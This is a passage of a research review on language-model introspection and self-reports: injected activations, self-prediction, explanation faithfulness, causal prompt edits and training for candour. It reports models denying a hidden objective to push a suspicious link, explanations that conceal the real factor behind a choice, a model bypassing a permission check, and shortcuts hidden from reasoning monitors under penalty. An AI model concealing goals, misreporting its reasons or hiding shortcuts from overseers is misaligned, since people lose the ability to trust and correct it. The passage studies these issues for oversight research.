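The router heads resolve part of Singh's objection, because reporting where a change occurred is more specific than reporting that something is odd. But Rubin and colleagues found that even an untrained network carries traces of the location. A circuit that picks up such a trace can produce a true report without being able to inspect anything else.

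Lindsey likewise thinks separate, narrow circuits are the simplest explanation of his results. If so, a model that reports injections reliably might still be wrong about its other states.

### Fooling a model about what it meant to say

Models sometimes use their earlier activations without being asked about an injection. In another of Lindsey's experiments, the model reads a sentence and is asked for the word that comes to mind, but the experimenter fills in an unrelated word, such as "bread", as its answer. When asked whether it meant to say that word, the model usually says it was an accident.

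Lindsey then repeated the experiment, but added the vector for "bread" to the model's activations while it read the sentence. Opus 4.1 claimed more often that it had meant to say "bread", and sometimes invented a reason. Adding the vector after the answer did not have this effect, so the model must have been using its activations from before the answer. The most effective layer was lower than in the injected-thoughts experiment, which supports the idea of separate circuits.

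The model's claim is grounded because it depends on an earlier internal state, but the claim is false, since the experimenter chose the word. Anyone who can write to a model's activations can cause this kind of false claim, so a remote listener would also need attestation of the software that runs the model.

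## Language models asked to explain and predict their own behaviour

People more often need to ask a language model about its decisions than about whether someone altered its activations. They might ask why it recommended one job applicant over another, or what it would have recommended if that applicant had been older. Researchers can check a prediction by giving the model the altered application. An explanation is harder to check because nobody has a list of the model's true reasons, so researchers mostly test what the explanation implies about other cases.

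A model may answer wrongly about its own behaviour because information about what drives that behaviour never reaches the part of the network that produces the answer, which is a problem of ability. The information may also be available but kept out of the answer by the model's training or instructions, which is a problem of candour.

### Predicting a single word

Binder, Chua and colleagues made an early claim in *Looking Inward* (2024) that models have privileged access to their own behaviour. Suppose a model would complete "Near the summits of Mount" with "Fuji". In a separate conversation, the researchers quote that prompt and ask for the second character of the response the model would give. To be correct, the model must answer "u" without first writing out the completion.

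The researchers trained each model on 30,000 questions about its own behaviour, then trained a second model on the same kind of data about the first model's behaviour. On new types of prompt, each model predicted its own behaviour better than the second model did.

| Model to predict | Its own accuracy | The other model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama) |

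Each model predicts its own behaviour better than the other model does, so the advantage can't be due to one model being more capable. More data didn't remove it either, since GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama's behaviour levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples.

Binder and colleagues tested grounding more directly in another experiment. They changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it further on 1,000 responses from a different model, without including any new questions about itself in the training. Where its behaviour had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7%.

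Binder and colleagues suggest that the model simulates itself, with some layers working out the answer "Fuji" and later ones picking out its second letter, "u". A perfect self-predictor is impossible, but the model doesn't have to be right about every prompt. Self-simulation would also explain why models failed to predict the main character of a story they would write, since a model can't work out a whole story before its first word. But models had no advantage over other models in predicting whether they would change an answer when asked "Are you sure?" Llama predicted its own behaviour correctly 74.5% of the time, and GPT-4o predicted Llama's behaviour correctly 76.5% of the time.

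Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, object that a model might predict itself well only because it resembles itself more than it resembles any other model. They tested 21 open models without extra training. For each pair of sentences, one grammatical and one not, they measured which sentence a model gave the higher probability, and separately asked it which was better English. If a model's answers draw on its own probabilities, they should match those probabilities better than they match the probabilities of a very similar model, such as one trained the same way from a different random start.

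The model's answers correlated only weakly with its own probabilities, never above 0.25, and just as well with those of a nearly identical model. A similar experiment on choosing the next word had the same result.

The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Before training, Binder's models also did little or no better than if they had always given the most common answer. Song's objection applies to the comparison between Llama and GPT-4o, which differ in many ways, but applies less to the experiment with changed behaviour, which involved no second predictor. A fairer test would compare Llama with a nearly identical model trained on Llama's behaviour, but even that might not settle the question, because the second model could predict Llama by simulating itself. In any case, a listener shouldn't rely on predictions that are right less than half the time.

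### Do explanations help an observer?

Researchers used to test models' explanations by adding a hint to the prompt, such as "A Stanford Professor thinks the answer is X", and checking whether the model mentioned the hint when the hint had changed its answer. Mayne and colleagues note that such hints rarely change newer models' answers, so the test now reveals little.

In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) instead measured whether an explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do next. Suppose a model predicts that a patient has heart disease and cites the patient's age. An observer would expect a different answer for a much younger patient with the same symptoms. If the model gives the same answer for both, its explanation has misled the observer.

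The observers in the study were five other models. Each one saw a question, the model's answer and a similar question, and predicted the answer to the similar question with and without the explanation. The score is the fraction of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

```
gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)
```

Mayne and colleagues tested whether explanations from 18 models helped an observer predict the models' answers, using 7,000 pairs of questions from real datasets about patients, employees, bank customers and moral dilemmas. They measured the gain as the share of the observer's errors that the explanations removed, so an improvement from 80% to 86% correct is a gain of 0.06/0.20 = 30%. Every model's explanations helped on average, with gains from 11.0% to 36.5%. The average gain was 42.8% on questions about diabetes but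 only 6.0% on moral dilemmas.

A gain of 100% is impossible because models don't always answer the same question in the same way, but this inconsistency accounts for only part of the shortfall. For one model, Qwen3-32B, knowing its most likely answer to every question would have given an observer a gain of 77.8%, compared with 35.6% for its explanations.

Mayne and colleagues tested whether a model has any advantage in explaining itself by replacing its explanations with those of models from other families that had given the same answer. The last column below shows the gain from another model's explanation divided by the gain from the model's own.

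| Model family | Gain from own explanation | Gain from another model's explanation | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 91% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 95% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 88% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 93% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 92% |

Most of the benefit therefore comes from having a sensible explanation of the answer, whichever model wrote it. Models' own explanations still did better than other models' explanations in every family, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. Some models could have drawn on reasoning they wrote before answering, but the Gemma models wrote none and their own explanations also did better.

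Mayne and colleagues interpret the difference as evidence of privileged access, although they also say in their own summary that models may simply have learned facts about themselves in training. Song's objection applies here too, because the substitute explanations always came from a different model family, and a closely related model might have explained the answers just as well.

The averages also obscure the explanations that misled observers. Depending on the model, 5–15% of explanations led all five observers to the wrong prediction. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between driving straight on, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It chose to go straight on and cited a principle of not taking active measures, giving no indication that the victims' sex mattered. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve into the men.

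The data give little support for the idea that models generally conceal their biases, though such cases might suggest it. In a task about predicting people's incomes, explanations were more likely to mislead when education or occupation differed between the two questions, but no more likely when sex, race or age did. Why an explanation misleads may not matter much to someone who has only that explanation to judge, because a misleading explanation looks no different from a good one.

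### Editing the prompt to find the cause

One advantage of the hint tests was that researchers knew the cause because they had planted it. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes CHIVE, a system developed at Anthropic that looks for the causes of odd behaviour in ordinary use. It works in four steps.

1. It runs a model on tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, and collects 30 responses to each.
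2. A second model reads the responses and picks out unexpected behaviour.
3. An AI agent proposes causes and tests them by editing the prompt, running the model again and measuring how often the behaviour still occurs.
4. A judge model scores how well these experiments support the agent's explanation.

One prompt asked Gemma 3 27B to explain a program containing this function:

```
function randomNum(max, min) {
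    return Math.floor(Math.random() * max) + min;
}
```

The call `randomNum(10, 2)` adds 2 to a random whole number from 0 to 9, so it returns a number from 2 to 11. Gemma gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 responses because of the misleading names `max` and `min`. When the agent renamed them `a` and `b`, Gemma made the mistake in only 1 of 30.

Karvonen and colleagues rely only on the measured effects of the edits, not on the agent's explanation, which may be incomplete or partly wrong. The claim that an edit matters counts as true if the edit changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if the change was at most 15 points. Renaming the parameters changed the frequency by 83 points.

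They then used these claims to test tools that read a model's activations. Claude Opus 4.8 read a conversation and estimated the probability that a given edit would change the behaviour. In some runs, it could also query one of three tools up to five times. One tool answers questions about activations, another describes them in words, and the third breaks them into features. None of the tools made the estimates more accurate than reading the conversation alone. The result was the same with predictors from OpenAI and Google, and when another model spent a night optimising how the predictor used the tools.

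The tools sometimes helped. In the `randomNum` case, one tool's description mentioned a random integer "between min and max", which pointed to the misleading names. But other outputs missed the relevant information or misled the predictor, and these cases cancelled out the benefit. The outputs usually mentioned both the edited part of the prompt and the behaviour, which the conversation already showed, but rarely connected the two. The output from the tool that describes activations in words stated a causal link for only 0.6% of the claims where the edit changed the behaviour.

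An explanation of behaviour is a claim about what would have happened under different conditions. A list of what was active at the time isn't enough to establish that claim, so even a model with perfect access to its own activations could have trouble explaining its behaviour.

The result also affects how people should read the reports AI companies publish about new models. Karvonen and colleagues give the example of a finding that a model viewed bypassing a permission check as legitimate. The finding is reassuring only if the model wouldn't have bypassed the check had it considered this illegitimate. They recommend treating such causal claims as suggestive until someone tests them by intervening. They also note that CHIVE mostly finds simple mistakes, and that the tools might work better on more sophisticated behaviour.

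The edits can also serve as training data. Karvonen and colleagues trained two models, Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B, to answer yes or no when asked whether a particular edit would change their behaviour. Both improved on new cases, including cases from a different source of prompts, and on hint tests, which the training had not included. Earlier methods transferred much less well. One gained 35 percentage points on hint tests but only 2 on ordinary benchmark questions.

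Training the models to write open-ended explanations had weaker and mixed results. Such explanations would be more useful than predictions of what a particular edit does, because they could point to a cause that nobody had thought to test. Anyone who can run the model can find out what an edit does by trying it.

The improvement also doesn't seem to depend on privileged access. A Llama model of similar size, trained on the same data about Qwen3-8B, predicted Qwen's behaviour as well as Qwen did.

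### Reports that share a cause with the behaviour

Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, looked for the difference between accurate and inaccurate reports inside the model. They trained Qwen3-32B to make choices for 100 fictional characters, each with hidden weights for five features of a product. Suppose Gregor Samsa is choosing a washing machine, and his weights are −100 for noise and −40 for price. On a scale from 0 to 1, machine A has noise 0.2 and price 0.8, and machine B has noise 0.6 and price 0.3. If the machines are otherwise the same, their scores are

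```
A:  −100 × 0.2 − 40 × 0.8  =  −52
B:  −100 × 0.6 − 40 × 0.3  =  −72
```

The correct choice is A. The training data contained only choices like this one, not the weights. The researchers asked the model in separate conversations how heavily it weighted each feature, so it couldn't look back at its earlier choices. It also couldn't work out the weights from common sense, because they were random.

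The researchers also inferred the weights from the model's choices. They then compared two checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training.

| Checkpoint | Correlation between intended weights and choices | Correlation between choices and reports |
|---|---|---|
| 1000 | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| 3000 | 0.92 | 0.83 |

The model had largely learned to choose correctly long before it could report how it chose. Its reports later became accurate, although nobody had trained it to give them. Smaller Qwen models learned the choices without developing accurate reports. In two of them, the reports ended up negatively correlated with the choices, which Atkinson and colleagues can't explain.

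When the researchers removed the effects of training from one layer at a time, they found that the later checkpoint relied on layers five or six places lower than the earlier one did. Since information moves only upwards through the layers, a preference stored too high may not reach the layers that put it into words. To test this, they trained only the lowest 10, 15 or 20 of the 40 layers of a smaller model. Its reports became markedly more accurate than when they also trained the higher layers. Developers may therefore be able to improve a model's self-reports by controlling which layers store what it learns.

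Atkinson and colleagues also tested whether a report and the behaviour it describes have a common cause. They trained 32 pairs of *adapters*, small sets of extra weights, adding one of each pair to the early checkpoint and the other to the late one. With either adapter, the model learned the same new character and chose well, but it gave accurate reports only at the late checkpoint. They then estimated how much each part of an adapter contributed to the choices and to the reports, and compared the two patterns using a similarity score. The score is 1 if the same parts matter in the same proportions, and about 0 if the patterns are unrelated.

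The average score was 0.34 for the accurate models and 0.08 for the inaccurate ones. Reports relied most on layer 38 in both groups. Choices also relied most on layer 38 in the accurate models, but on layer 49 in the inaccurate ones.

As a further check, the researchers switched on only the parts that mattered most for one task and measured how much of the adapter's effect on the other task returned. Accurate models needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts than less accurate models to recover the same share of the effect.

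Nobody has to understand a report to apply this test, so it could work on a report in an unreadable code. But it isn't yet reliable enough to judge a single model. The scores of the accurate models have a standard deviation of 0.26, so an accurate model one standard deviation below the average scores 0.08, the same as a typical inaccurate one. Such a model might be giving right answers for unrelated reasons, like the fixed string that happens to match the counter. Also, all the accurate adapters in the main comparison used the late checkpoint, so part of the difference in scores might come from the checkpoints rather than the accuracy of the reports.

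### Ability without candour

A model can also give a false report when the relevant information is in its prompt, where it can read it without inspecting its activations. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2026) gave GPT-4.1 an ordinary task and a secret one, and told it never to reveal the secret one. For example, while acting as a tutor, it had to get the user to accept a suspicious link. When the researchers asked whether it had hidden goals, it always answered no.

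The researchers then trained the model on 770 short conversations about school-level facts. In half of them, the model gave a false answer and then, when asked, said the answer was false. In the other half, it gave a true answer and confirmed it. None of the conversations mentioned secret objectives.

After this training, called *self-report fine-tuning*, the model usually disclosed that it had a hidden objective. Li and colleagues measured this with the F1 score, which combines the share of hidden objectives that the model discloses with the share of its disclosures that are correct. The score rose from 0 to 0.98, where 1 is perfect, and the model claimed a hidden objective in at most 1% of conversations where it had none. Under further questioning, the model revealed between 28% and 100% of the objective's details, depending on the task, compared with none before the training. The results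 held up in three of the four tasks when the instructions also supplied an innocent cover story.

Variations on the training data suggest why it worked. When the model learned only to disown false answers that the researchers had inserted, without learning to produce them itself, it later revealed none of the details. Li and colleagues also used hard questions that the model consistently got wrong. The effect mostly disappeared when they labelled these answers false in the training data, but much of it returned when they labelled them true, as the model normally would. The model therefore seems to have learned to make its reports match its own assessment, rather than just to say "no" after a mistake.

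The trained model may have disclosed some objectives because it had become less likely to follow the order to keep them secret. When a user's instructions conflicted with the developer's, it followed the developer's 61% of the time, down from 72%. Li and colleagues think this contributed to the disclosures but was probably not the main cause. The training didn't stop the model from pursuing the objectives.

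Self-report fine-tuning can't make up for missing ability. An objective that a model learns in training may never appear in its prompt, and the model may be unable to put it into words. The early checkpoint in Atkinson's experiment similarly acted on preferences that it couldn't report accurately, and more candour would probably not have helped.

Training could also make a model less candid. Developers can read the reasoning a model writes before it answers to look for shortcuts, which are ways of scoring well without doing a task as intended. Suppose a model takes 100 shortcuts in a set of tasks and mentions 90 of them. A developer then penalises the model whenever its reasoning mentions a shortcut, and mentions fall to 40. The developer can't tell from the reasoning alone whether the model now takes fewer shortcuts or still takes all 100 and leaves 60 out.
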